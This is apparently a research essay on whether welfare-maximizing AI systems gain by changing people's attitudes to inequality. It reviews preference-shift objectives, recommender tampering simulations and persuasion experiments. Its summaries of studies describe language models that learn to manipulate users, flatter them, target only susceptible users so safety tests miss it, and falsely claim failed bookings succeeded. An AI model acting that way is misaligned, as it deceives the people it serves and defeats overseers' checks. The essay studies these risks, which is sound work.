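Carroll et al. compare eight methods, including the three in the table above. Here is how all eight would apply to the two colleagues.

| Objective | Attitudes that count | Does persuasion pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those people have in each period | Yes, from three months |
| Final reward | Those people have at the end | Yes, from two months |
| Initial reward | Those people had at the start | No |
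| Natural shifts reward | Those people would have had in each period without the AI | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the AI must not alter how they develop | The rule forbids it |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, and the AI ignores all later periods | No |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer chooses | No |
| ParetoUD | Every set people could come to have | No |

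Current systems match the items on this list only loosely, and only under strong simplifying assumptions. Carroll and colleagues place recommender systems that learn from clicks over long periods closest to real-time reward. Training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, because the rater judges after reading the whole reply. It resembles myopic reward if each reply counts as a step.

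Under six of the eight objectives, the AI leaves the colleagues' attitudes alone. This makes the problem look easier than it is, because the example gives the AI only two options, and the weaknesses of these six objectives appear when it has more.

Scoring an AI by people's initial attitudes can lead it to keep those attitudes from changing. Suppose staff tolerate pay gaps when the assistant arrives, with weights on the gap that add up to 0.4, but would mind the gaps more as they learned who earns what. If the weights rose to 0.8, a transfer of 10 from the richer colleague would raise the score under the new weights even if only 3 arrived, but it would lower the score under the initial weights. If staff who minded the gap would push the transfer through, the AI gets a higher score by keeping them from minding it. Measuring attitudes again later does not reliably solve this, because staff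 whom the AI has kept tolerant will report that they are tolerant.

Scoring by initial attitudes can also give the AI a reason to make people *more* averse to inequality. Suppose the weights start at 0.8 and the richer colleague can agree to give up 10, of which the poorer colleague receives 5. The richer colleague refuses with a beta of 0.33 but would agree with a beta of 0.7. Judged by initial attitudes, the transfer raises the score from 68 to 75 a month. If raising the richer colleague's beta lowers the score by 20 points once, doing so increases the total score over a horizon of four months or more.

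In the same office, an AI scored by current attitudes would instead weaken people's inequity aversion. With the richer colleague's beta at 0.7, incomes of 35 and 60 score 65.75, below the starting score of 68, whereas halving everyone's weights raises the score to 84. The two AIs act differently because half the transfer is lost. If the richer colleague could share without loss until both earned 50, either AI would gain by making that colleague care more about inequity, since equal incomes score 100 whatever people's attitudes are.

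Carroll and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man wants above all to be a poet, but writing poetry makes him hate being one. An AI scored by his original ambition keeps him writing anyway. The richer colleague's office likewise ends up with a lower score, judged by the new attitudes of the people there, than it had before.

Natural shifts reward avoids lock-in by scoring the AI by the attitudes people would have developed without it, which a company might estimate from an office that has no assistant. But if managers in that office discourage any talk of pay, the score includes their effect on attitudes. The AI also gets no credit for helping anyone think about fairness better than they would have alone. And if staff would have stayed egalitarian without the AI, the AI has the same reason as before to raise the richer colleague's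 beta.

Privileged reward has the same problem as Sen's measure whenever the designer picks egalitarian weights. It removes the AI's gain from making people mind inequality less, but the designer has to decide how much inequality ought to matter. Scoring the AI by people's own preferences was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

The constrained objective blocks persuading people to care either more or less about inequity, but it also blocks much that is harmless or useful. If the assistant truthfully tells an employee what colleagues earn, the employee may come to dislike the pay gap more, which could violate the constraint. A pay rise could also violate it. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues try, inaction is the only optimal policy under this objective.

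ParetoUD is meant to permit influence that is clearly welcome. The AI may adopt a policy only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every set of preferences people could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that no other can beat under one set of preferences without scoring lower under another. For the two colleagues, a transfer of 10 of which 5 arrives would pass, because it raises the score under both the original attitudes and the softened ones. If only 3 arrives, the transfer raises the score under the original attitudes but lowers it under the softened ones, so the rule blocks it.

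So attitudes that nobody in the office holds can block a transfer that everyone's present attitudes, added together, support. If the AI could push the sum of the weights down to −0.2, even a lossless transfer would fail, because the score of people who enjoyed the gap would fall from 108 to 104. The rule tests a transfer against every attitude the AI could produce, so the more persuasive the AI is, the less redistribution it is allowed to carry out.

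### Why shorter horizons help only partly

In the example, an AI that looks one or two months ahead and scores each month by current attitudes never persuades anyone. This suggests a simple remedy: keep the horizon short. Carroll and colleagues find some support for it. An AI cannot learn during training to use a form of influence that takes longer than its horizon, and a short horizon may end before the gains from influence make up for the losses.

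Other kinds of influence raise the score immediately and do their damage later. Clickbait gets clicks at first but erodes trust over time, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. At work, the assistant might tell staff that the pay gaps are smaller than they are. Suppose this adds 5 points in the month it happens but subtracts 3 points in every later month, because people find out and trust the assistant less. An AI with a horizon of one or two months would mislead them. With a horizon of three months it would stop, but at that horizon persuasion starts to produce a net gain, so no horizon in this example avoids both.

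It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on how long the viewer would keep watching in that session. The system chose one video at a time, but each prediction covered the rest of the session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if such a system is repeatedly retrained on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans over the whole session. An assistant that picks each answer by its predicted effect on next year's staff survey effectively has a one-year horizon.

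*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to keep training short-sighted without making the system's behaviour short-sighted. Training rewards each action on its own, and the reward includes an overseer's judgment of whether the action is a good idea for the long term. The AI never learns from what happens later. In the office, it would get no credit when staff became easier to please, unless the overseer had foreseen this and approved. That removes the AI's own incentive to discover persuasion. But a manager who would like a workforce that complains less about pay might approve of soothing answers, and if that approval were worth more than 20 points, persuasion would bring a net gain within a single month.

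### Ignoring gains that come through changed attitudes

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes letting the AI plan far ahead but giving it no credit for gains that come through certain routes. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. Its examples include people's political beliefs and preferences, and attitudes to inequality seem to fit the definition well.

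The method starts with a causal diagram. In the office, the AI assistant's actions affect pay and attitudes, both of which affect the score. Attitudes also affect pay, because people bargain over pay gaps they mind. The designer marks attitudes as delicate and cuts every path from the AI's actions to attitudes, including paths through pay. The AI then evaluates an action by simulating its consequences with attitudes developing as they would have under some default action.

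In this simulation, persuasion loses 20 points and changes nothing else, so it is never worthwhile. A transfer that moves the colleagues to 40 and 60 still gets full credit.

Carroll and colleagues group this method with natural shifts reward, but it is stricter in one respect. Natural shifts reward replaces the attitudes in the score but uses actual pay, while Farquhar and colleagues also simulate what pay would have been if attitudes had not changed. In the simulation, the richer colleague still has a beta of 0.33 and still refuses to share, so the AI gains nothing by raising that beta. The method removes the incentive to make people mind inequality either less or more.

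The designer has to choose the default. The simplest option is to hold attitudes fixed as they are now, which works if they would not have changed much anyway. The designer could also assume a rule for how attitudes drift, or simulate how they would develop under a policy that everyone trusts, such as giving the answers a good personnel officer would give. Farquhar and colleagues consider this last option the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole office.

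Removing the incentive does not stop the AI from changing people's attitudes by accident. Farquhar and colleagues show this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. When the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent takes the long way round. But if a random error makes it push the person in anyway, it then takes the short path. An assistant that had accidentally reduced people's inequity aversion would likewise take the lower aversion as given, and would no longer make some transfers it would have made before.

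The method is therefore safe only if accidental effects are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and admit that it is hard to prove. In their simulated recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it. An AI that uses the method can still have an influence incentive as Carroll and colleagues define it, because their definition counts side effects.

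Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot measure the quantity that the AI is supposed to maximize. That quantity depends on how pay would develop if the AI acted one way while people's attitudes developed as though it had acted another way, and nobody can observe both at once. The designer therefore needs further assumptions or a simulator.

The designer also has to decide what counts as delicate. If the designer marks people's attitudes to fairness as delicate but forgets their perception of inequality, the AI still gains by hiding inequality from them.

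### Limits on influence, and preferences about being changed

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and often desirable, so they would let the AI change people within limits while it maximizes an estimate of their well-being. They do not test the proposal, and they leave open how large the limits should be and how to measure preferences.

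One constraint is a budget for influence. The designer compares people's preferences in each period with what they would have been under a baseline policy, adds up the differences, and caps both the total and the difference in any one period. Halving the colleagues' weights from 0.8 to 0.4 uses up 0.4 in the second month and another 0.4 in the third. With a three-month budget of 0.4, the AI could still lower the weights to 0.6, which would raise the monthly score from 68 to 76. If making this smaller change took 10 points off the total score, the AI would gain 6 points over the three months. The budget limits the damage, but the AI still gains by making people mind inequality less.

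Kanwal and Tran also require that people endorse the outcome by their final preferences. This is a weak safeguard for the two colleagues. They might regret the 20 points lost through persuasion, but they would judge the gap by the attitudes the AI gave them.

Under another constraint, the AI must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. This would stop it from hiding or understating the gaps, but not from persuading a well-informed employee that comparing salaries is petty, because Kanwal and Tran apply the constraint only to factual errors, not to moral disagreement.

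They acknowledge that comparing the AI with no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences already reflect structural harm, such as discrimination. Staff who have come to expect low pay over many years may hardly mind it. A budget measured from that starting point would preserve their resignation and count any attempt to help them question it as influence.

The numbers in the model are not enough to determine whether a change is welcome. Carroll and colleagues demonstrate this with two examples that have the same mathematics. In one, an AI turns a man into a conspiracy theorist, and in the other, an AI trainer nudges a tired woman into exercising. Both people are glad of the change afterward. Most people would object to the first change and many would accept the second, so a formula based only on the rewards must give the wrong answer for one of them. Persuading someone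 to mind a pay gap less could resemble the first example if their complaint was fair, or the second if it was petty.

Asking people how they want to change would supply some of the missing information. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes meta-preferences, which are about what one's preferences should be, from preferences about how they change. An employee might want to be less envious and still object to the company's assistant making them so without telling them. The model Carroll and colleagues use can represent such wishes only indirectly, and they suggest extending it so that people can rate the change itself.

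Whether such a rating deters persuasion would depend on how it enters the score. If the colleagues' objection counted once, as a deduction of 100 points, persuasion would still give the higher total score, but from the ninth month instead of the third. To rule persuasion out at every horizon, the score would have to deduct at least 16 points for the objection in every later month. But an AI that can change how much people mind a pay gap may also be able to change how much they mind having been persuaded. If the score used their current view of the persuasion, the AI would gain by changing that view too.

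## Simulations and trained systems: whether optimizers learn to change preferences

Changing people's attitudes can improve an AI's score on its objective, but the AI may never learn this. Nobody tells it that attitudes can change, and the gain may come long after the conversation that caused it. Researchers have tested, mostly with simulated users, whether learning systems discover such gains on their own. Chatbots in public use also provide some indirect evidence.

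### Simulated recommender systems

A news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call the incentive to change users "hidden" if a system would not learn to act on it however long it trained. They wanted to know under what conditions a system does learn to act on it.

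In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its score by 0.5 points now and raises it by 1 point in the next round. Training rewards only the immediate result, so the agent should learn to defect, and with ordinary training it did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate. One likely reason is that copies that were already cooperating were collecting the benefits of their earlier choices, so they had higher scores when the copies were compared.

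The same thing happened in a toy news recommender. Each article at the top of the page increased the user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Population-based training improved the predictions sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up the whole audience. The additional drift appeared only in systems with an accuracy above 60%, so tests on weaker systems may miss the problem. Krueger and colleagues removed the problem from the simple tests by rotating the copies through different environments, so that no copy benefited from the changes it had made, but this did not work for the recommender.

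Krueger and colleagues built some drift into this simulation. They found that changing the training method can increase the drift even when the target stays the same. A company might reward its pay assistant only for the immediate effect of each answer, then choose between versions of the assistant by the latest staff survey. That choice could bring back the long horizon the company had tried to avoid. The shrinking audience in the simulation points to another risk, because average welfare among current staff also rises if the people who mind pay gaps most resign.

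Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a system that has to give up clicks to change its users. It makes 30 recommendations to one person, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and tries to get as many clicks as it can. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Each right-wing article this user sees raises their chance of clicking on later left-wing ones, up to 75%.

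The system's only inputs were its past recommendations and the user's clicks. With left-wing users, it spent about the first quarter of the session identifying their political leaning. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they had come to like more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist's opinions could not be shifted, and the system recommended what this user already liked.

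Like the pay assistant's first month of persuasion, this is an investment, but it gained the recommender surprisingly little. A crude rule that tried sources at random for ten recommendations and then stayed with the most successful one scored about as well. Yet the system learned to polarize users every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it, so the existence of a harmless policy that scores nearly as well is little protection. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed the polarizing effect, deliberately simplifying findings that exposure to opposing views can harden people's opinions.

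In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured what simulated users lose when a recommender changes their preferences. The users gradually come to prefer what they expect the recommender to offer, much as staff might stop minding a pay gap that they don't expect to close. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one that used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to plan over a ten-step session. They valued the recommendations by users' current preferences, by their initial ones, and by those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. These correspond to real-time, initial and natural shifts reward in the list of eight objectives.

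| Preferences used to value the recommendations | Short-sighted | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Planning ahead raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49, but the recommendations had almost no value when judged by users' initial preferences. The system in the last column has the highest sum of all three values, as expected, because it was trained to maximize that sum. Its engagement is more informative. It was about 30% below that of the unrestricted long-horizon system, but only 8% below that of the short-sighted one.

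A real company can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated sessions of past clicks. The model correctly ranked the penalized long-horizon system above the unpenalized one, but it overestimated the unpenalized system's sum as 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33. A company that audited its assistant this way might notice a shift in attitudes but underestimate its size.

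Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. In all three simulations, the researchers supplied a way to change users, and the systems learned to exploit it without being told it was there. Simulated users cannot show whether real people's attitudes to pay can be changed in this way.

More recent work has brought practice closer to the conditions these papers warned about. *RecoMind* (2025) describes how to move very large recommenders from ordinary prediction to reinforcement learning over a whole session, using a company's existing prediction models to simulate users. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) compares policies over ten turns with a simulated user learned from data. Both study engagement, and neither tests whether a system gains by changing what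 people like.

Simulated users have also become more lifelike. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) uses language models to simulate users. Each user has a base profile drawn from a real person's history and another profile that changes with what the user sees. The designers still have to decide how strongly the base profile limits changes in the user.

Two papers from 2025 consider users who resist a recommender system's influence. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, a person who keeps clicking at the same rate ends up with a weighted average of their original opinion and the position of the recommended content. A person who gradually stops using the system returns to their original opinion. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* studies people who deliberately ignore some recommendations, and finds conditions under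 which they prefer to do this even though they see less content. An employee could likewise stop asking the assistant about pay, provided they noticed that their views were changing.

A change in what a recommender system shows people can also be mistaken for a change in their preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment and explains how temporarily showing people more of one kind of content can alter their feeds long afterwards. The system had underestimated how much they liked this content, and the intervention gave it the data to correct its estimate, so the users may have liked the content all along. Anyone testing a pay assistant would therefore need to measure staff attitudes separately from what the assistant shows them.

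### Language models trained on user feedback

A language model can write new text that might influence a particular person, whereas a recommender can only choose among existing items. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from users played by other language models. The conversations covered therapy, booking travel, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions.

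The model was almost entirely harmless at first. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted to hear that, and agreed with political views however extreme. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only some users reward harmful advice. When 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognize them from their background and treated everyone else properly. An assistant that used persuasion only on the employees most open to it would be similarly hard to catch, because most staff would never see it.

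The travel assistant is the closest example to a system weakening a wish instead of fulfilling it. Its booking tool always returned an error that users could not see, and users tended to react badly if the assistant told them about it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

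Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the trained model more often talked people out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect as harmful. This suggests that the rule against making people's factual beliefs less accurate may not be enough. An assistant that can neither close the pay gaps nor lie about them may learn to make staff care less about them instead.

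The other safeguards also had limited success. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. They did improve the model's results on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. When only 2% of users were susceptible, these tests showed no difference between the trained model and the original, even without the safety examples. Filtering the training data helped in some settings, but none of the four versions Williams and colleagues tried was clearly best.

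The researchers also had the therapy model write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A reviewer would expect the same justification from an AI told to maximize welfare, so its stated reasons would be of little help in judging what it was doing.

The study supports only limited conclusions. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected problems, and acknowledge that the feedback in the harmful-advice setting was unrealistic. Each conversation lasted only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten steps produced no significant increase in harm, apparently because the training was too unstable. The effect also appeared in other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, but all of these are much weaker than the assistants companies now offer.

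A more basic difficulty in applying the study to inequity aversion is that the model mostly learned to go along with what users already wanted. An employee who resents a pay gap would probably give a thumbs-up to a reply saying the resentment is justified, so training on approval could make people mind inequality more. A welfare score that subtracts for resentment would instead reward making people mind it less. The study shows that a model can learn to influence the user when it can't do the task, but the direction of that influence depends on how the model is scored.

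### Chatbots in public use

Something like this happened outside the laboratory on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update, which, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, was so sycophantic that it endorsed harmful ideas.

According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward in training, and changes to memory and to how recent the data was may also have contributed to the sycophancy. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but that favourable ratings from users in a trial persuaded OpenAI to release it anyway.

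So users' ratings favoured a model that its maker soon judged to be worse. The episode is not a clean test, because several things changed at once, and it concerns approval of a chatbot's replies, not lasting attitudes. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a sensible remedy for flattery, which pleases people at first but not for long. However, a longer horizon also increases the reward for changing what satisfies people, as in the example of the two colleagues who earn 30 and 70.

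Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of changed beliefs, values and actions in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. The study, led by Anthropic, used other Claude models to classify the conversations. One category covers users who hand their moral judgments over to the assistant, and severe cases of this made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The assistant mostly judged people's characters, but it also frequently said what somebody deserved. Such claims could change how a person feels about a colleague's salary.

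Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They found no case in which a user's value judgments had actually been distorted. This is weak evidence that such distortion doesn't happen, because the method covers only one conversation at a time and relies on users to show in that conversation that something went wrong. An employee who gradually comes to mind a pay gap less has nothing to regret and no reason to mention the change.

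In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings were well below average where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their values, often because they expressed regret. Ratings were above average where users had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed it was false.

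Training doesn't necessarily reward such replies, though. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people would prefer and whose predictions serve as a reward in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Stronger selection didn't make harmful replies much more or less common, so this preference model seems neither to encourage nor to discourage them.

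### An AI that could change only the payouts

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to win people's votes but gave it no way to talk to them. In their game, one of four players receives 10 coins a round and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player decides how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60%, and a referee divides the fund among them. The players try two referees for ten rounds each, then vote on which one to keep for the final rounds, with real money at stake. The AI practised on neural networks that imitated how earlier players had behaved and voted.

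The AI-designed rule won more votes than each of the three standard rules that Koster and colleagues tested. It won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares, 60.8% against a libertarian rule that returned each player's own contribution with the growth added, and 54.5% against a rule that paid players by the fraction of their coins they had contributed. In the most unequal groups, there was no reliable difference between the AI-designed rule and this third rule. In a further test, 63.3% of players preferred the AI-designed rule to human referees who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote.

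The AI's rule also rewarded people for the fraction they gave, which favoured the poorer players, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. It therefore reduced inequality and punished free riders without simply equalizing payouts.

The design left the AI little chance to win in any other way. All players saw everyone's contributions and payouts, so it could not hide the gaps. If a payout changed somebody's idea of fairness, the AI gained nothing in later training, because each new test used new players. People can also vote out of self-interest, so winning votes is not the same as satisfying their inequity aversion. Since no version of the AI could persuade players, we can't tell whether it would have favored persuasion over redistribution.

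### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave the optimizer a way to change people's attitudes to fairness. A suitable experiment could keep the groups of four but drop the investment stage. The players would start with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, and the AI could move coins between them and send each of them messages. Its score would be the sum of their Fehr-Schmidt utilities. The researchers would measure alpha and beta through individual choices between allocations, not through games.

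Suppose alpha and beta add up to 0.8 for every player. The 22 coins then give a starting score of 17.2. If transfers are free, the AI can give everyone 5.5 coins and score 22, and persuasion can't raise the score further. If half of every transfer is lost, full equality leaves each player with about 4.9 coins and gives a score of 19.4. Messages that halved everyone's alpha and beta would raise the score to 19.6 without any transfers, and any transfer after that would lower it.

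| Cost of transfers | Attitudes that count | Best policy if messages can halve the weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | Current | Equalize payouts |
| Half of each transfer is lost | Current | Persuade and leave payouts alone |
| Half of each transfer is lost | Initial | Equalize payouts |

A small penalty for each message would discourage the AI from persuading people when doing so wouldn't raise its score. The prediction in the middle row depends heavily on how persuadable the players are. If messages could lower the sum of the weights only from 0.8 to 0.6, persuasion alone would score 18.4, and the AI would score higher by equalizing.

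The researchers would also need to know whether the AI had changed attitudes *because* this raised its score. Kasirzadeh and Evans define tampering by comparing the policy a system learned with the one it would have learned if its actions had no effect on people's preferences. The researchers could test for this by training a second copy of the AI on simulated players whose attitudes never change, then comparing the messages the two copies write. They could also ask the real players what everyone else had received, to check whether the AI had changed their perception of the gaps instead of their attitude to them. Measuring attitudes again some weeks later would show whether the effect lasted.

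Starting with simulated players would be cheap and would show whether current systems find the strategy at all. But the experimenters would have to set in advance how much a message can change a simulated player's alpha. That number would largely determine the result, and it can only be measured with real players.

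## Controlled experiments: whether attitudes to inequality can be changed, and by AI

No known experiment has measured people's alpha and beta before and after a conversation with an AI. But researchers have changed how people respond to unfair splits, how serious a problem they think inequality is, and which economic policies they support. These changes are easy to confuse, but they affect a welfare score differently.

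The weights in the welfare formula change only when people's attitudes to fairness change. A changed belief alters how much inequality they perceive, and their policy views don't appear in the formula. For example, an employee might turn against a higher minimum salary because they think it would lead to job losses, but still resent the pay gap as much as before.

### Learning from another person's sense of fairness

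The experiment that comes closest to changing alpha and beta uses the ultimatum game. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues recruited 200 Americans online and asked each to accept or reject a series of offers, ranging from about 10 to about 90 out of 100. At first, almost everyone rejected low offers often and generous ones rarely, as earlier research would predict.

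Participants then answered 100 offers on behalf of another player, called the Teacher, whose responses the researchers had scripted. After each decision they learned what the Teacher would have preferred. Half of the participants had a Teacher who objected only to getting less than the other player, while the rest had one who also objected to getting more. Finally, everyone played for themselves again.

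The second group became more willing to reject generous offers than the first, by about 10 percentage points for offers of 70 and 15 for offers of 90. Its ratings of how fair these offers were also fell by about one point on a seven-point scale, relative to the first group's. In a further experiment with 200 other people, the Teacher gave no feedback on the most extreme offers, but the groups still differed by 12 percentage points for offers of 90. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues conclude that people had worked out the Teacher's general attitude and partly adopted it.

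Editors at eLife, which publishes its reviews, rated the evidence "incomplete". One reviewer points out that every participant had a Teacher, so the two groups could differ because one learned to reject generous offers or because the other learned to accept them. The reviewer argues that the results of the second experiment fit learning to accept. Rejections of the most generous offers fell among people whose Teacher accepted such offers, and did not change significantly in the other group. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues agree that future work needs a stricter comparison, but note that in their earlier study of low offers, people whose Teacher answered at random hardly changed.

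The reviewer's explanation is the more worrying one if an AI is maximizing a welfare score, because the score rises when people stop minding being ahead of others. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues wanted to know whether people can learn to mind it, but if the reviewer is right, a single session with someone untroubled by an advantage was enough to make people more comfortable with having one.

A dislike of being ahead also doesn't easily explain why someone would reject a generous offer. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, a person offered 90 out of 100 has a utility of 90 − 80β, so they would reject it only if β were above 1.125. They would reject 70 only if β were above 1.75. Both figures exceed the model's limit of 1. Some participants may instead have kept applying a rule they had just practised many times, or done what they thought the researchers wanted.

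Another reviewer suggested estimating each participant's own alpha and beta before and after the Teacher, which would have helped settle the matter. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues continued to use rejection rates instead. They did use the Fehr-Schmidt function to model how participants learned the Teacher's preferences. This model fitted the data better than one in which people learn the right response to each offer separately, but the reviewers think simpler explanations of the learning remain possible.

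The experiment provides less evidence about alpha, because both Teachers rejected low offers. Neither gave people an example of someone who did not mind being behind, which is the example an AI with this incentive would have reason to give the lowest earners.

### Unfair treatment by an AI

An AI can also affect how people respond to unfairness even when it doesn't argue for anything. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which participants first received an unfair share of money or work from either an AI or a human. In a later game, they could give up some of their own reward to punish a different player who had acted selfishly.

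| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair AI | Punished after an unfair human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in both games | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| A year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| A year after ChatGPT's release | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| Unfair share of work, then a choice with real payoffs | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

In all four experiments, people punished less after unfair treatment by an AI than by a human. Punishment rates were much higher in the last three, probably because the game played after the unfair treatment then included a fair player too, whom participants rewarded when they punished the selfish one. Zhang, Kyung and colleagues attribute the AI's effect to people blaming an AI less than a human for the same unfair decision, which weakens their desire to punish injustice, even when the next offender is human.

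The name "indifference" may be too strong. The experiments compare an unfair AI with an unfair human, so the human may have made people more willing to punish while the AI changed nothing. Willingness to punish is also not the same as alpha, since someone may dislike a gap as much as ever but see no point in punishing anyone for it.

A designer could still mistake this effect for a fall in alpha, because alpha measured in games partly reflects the wish to punish. If people punish less after dealing with an unfair AI, a company that measured its staff's alpha with an ultimatum game would get a lower alpha and a higher welfare score. An assistant that took over salary decisions from managers might produce the same result without changing any salaries or mentioning fairness, though nobody has tested this. Reducing people's willingness to punish would also weaken the threat of punishment, which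 in Fehr and Schmidt's model can keep a group cooperating.

Flattery from chatbots can similarly affect how people treat one another. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people talk to chatbots about personal conflicts. Those whose chatbot took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They nevertheless rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

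These conflicts were not about pay, and flattery would probably affect high and low earners differently. Telling the highest earner that they deserve all their pay could lower their beta, while telling the lowest earner that they are right to feel cheated could raise their alpha. The users' preference for the flattering chatbot matters more here, because if a company relied on staff ratings to catch an assistant that was making people less considerate, the ratings might go up.

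### From beliefs to policy views

The main benchmark from before chatbots is *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), by Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues. In online experiments, they showed Americans interactive information about income inequality and taxes. This strongly affected their views about inequality but only slightly changed their support for taxes and transfers. The exception was the estate tax. Support for it more than doubled among people who were told how few estates pay it.

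People who learn that incomes are further apart than they thought may well become more concerned, even if they mind a gap of any given size just as much as before. The experiments therefore don't show that information changes alpha or beta. But they show that concern about inequality and support for reducing it can change by very different amounts, so one shouldn't be inferred from the other.

Chatbots have since moved policy views much further. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an August 2025 experiment in which four models argued against raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. The typical conversation lasted seven turns, in which the participant wrote 68 words and the chatbot 614. The conversations raised the share of people on the chatbot's side by 13.6 percentage points. In an earlier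 study, a campaign advertisement against the increase had shifted opinion by 9.7 points, or 5.9 points after Chen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the two studies' participants.

That November, Chen and colleagues tested newer models, which argued against whatever each participant believed. On the minimum wage, the effect ranged from 10.7 points for Grok 4 to 16.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across both rounds of the study, the researchers report only one conversation in which a chatbot declined to argue its side.

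These results do not clearly show whether the chatbots changed anyone's attitude to fairness. Chen and colleagues told some of the models to rely on information and others simply to persuade. Those told simply to persuade appealed more to morals and values, including fairness, and cited fewer figures. Yet in the November round the two instructions had nearly the same effect on views about the minimum wage, 14.0 points with the instruction to use information and 13.7 without it. A person could have changed sides because they now expected job losses, or because they no longer thought low pay was unfair.

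A larger study suggests that AI changes attitudes through beliefs. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two approaches that rely less on facts did worse than this basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a technique campaigners use in long, personal conversations.

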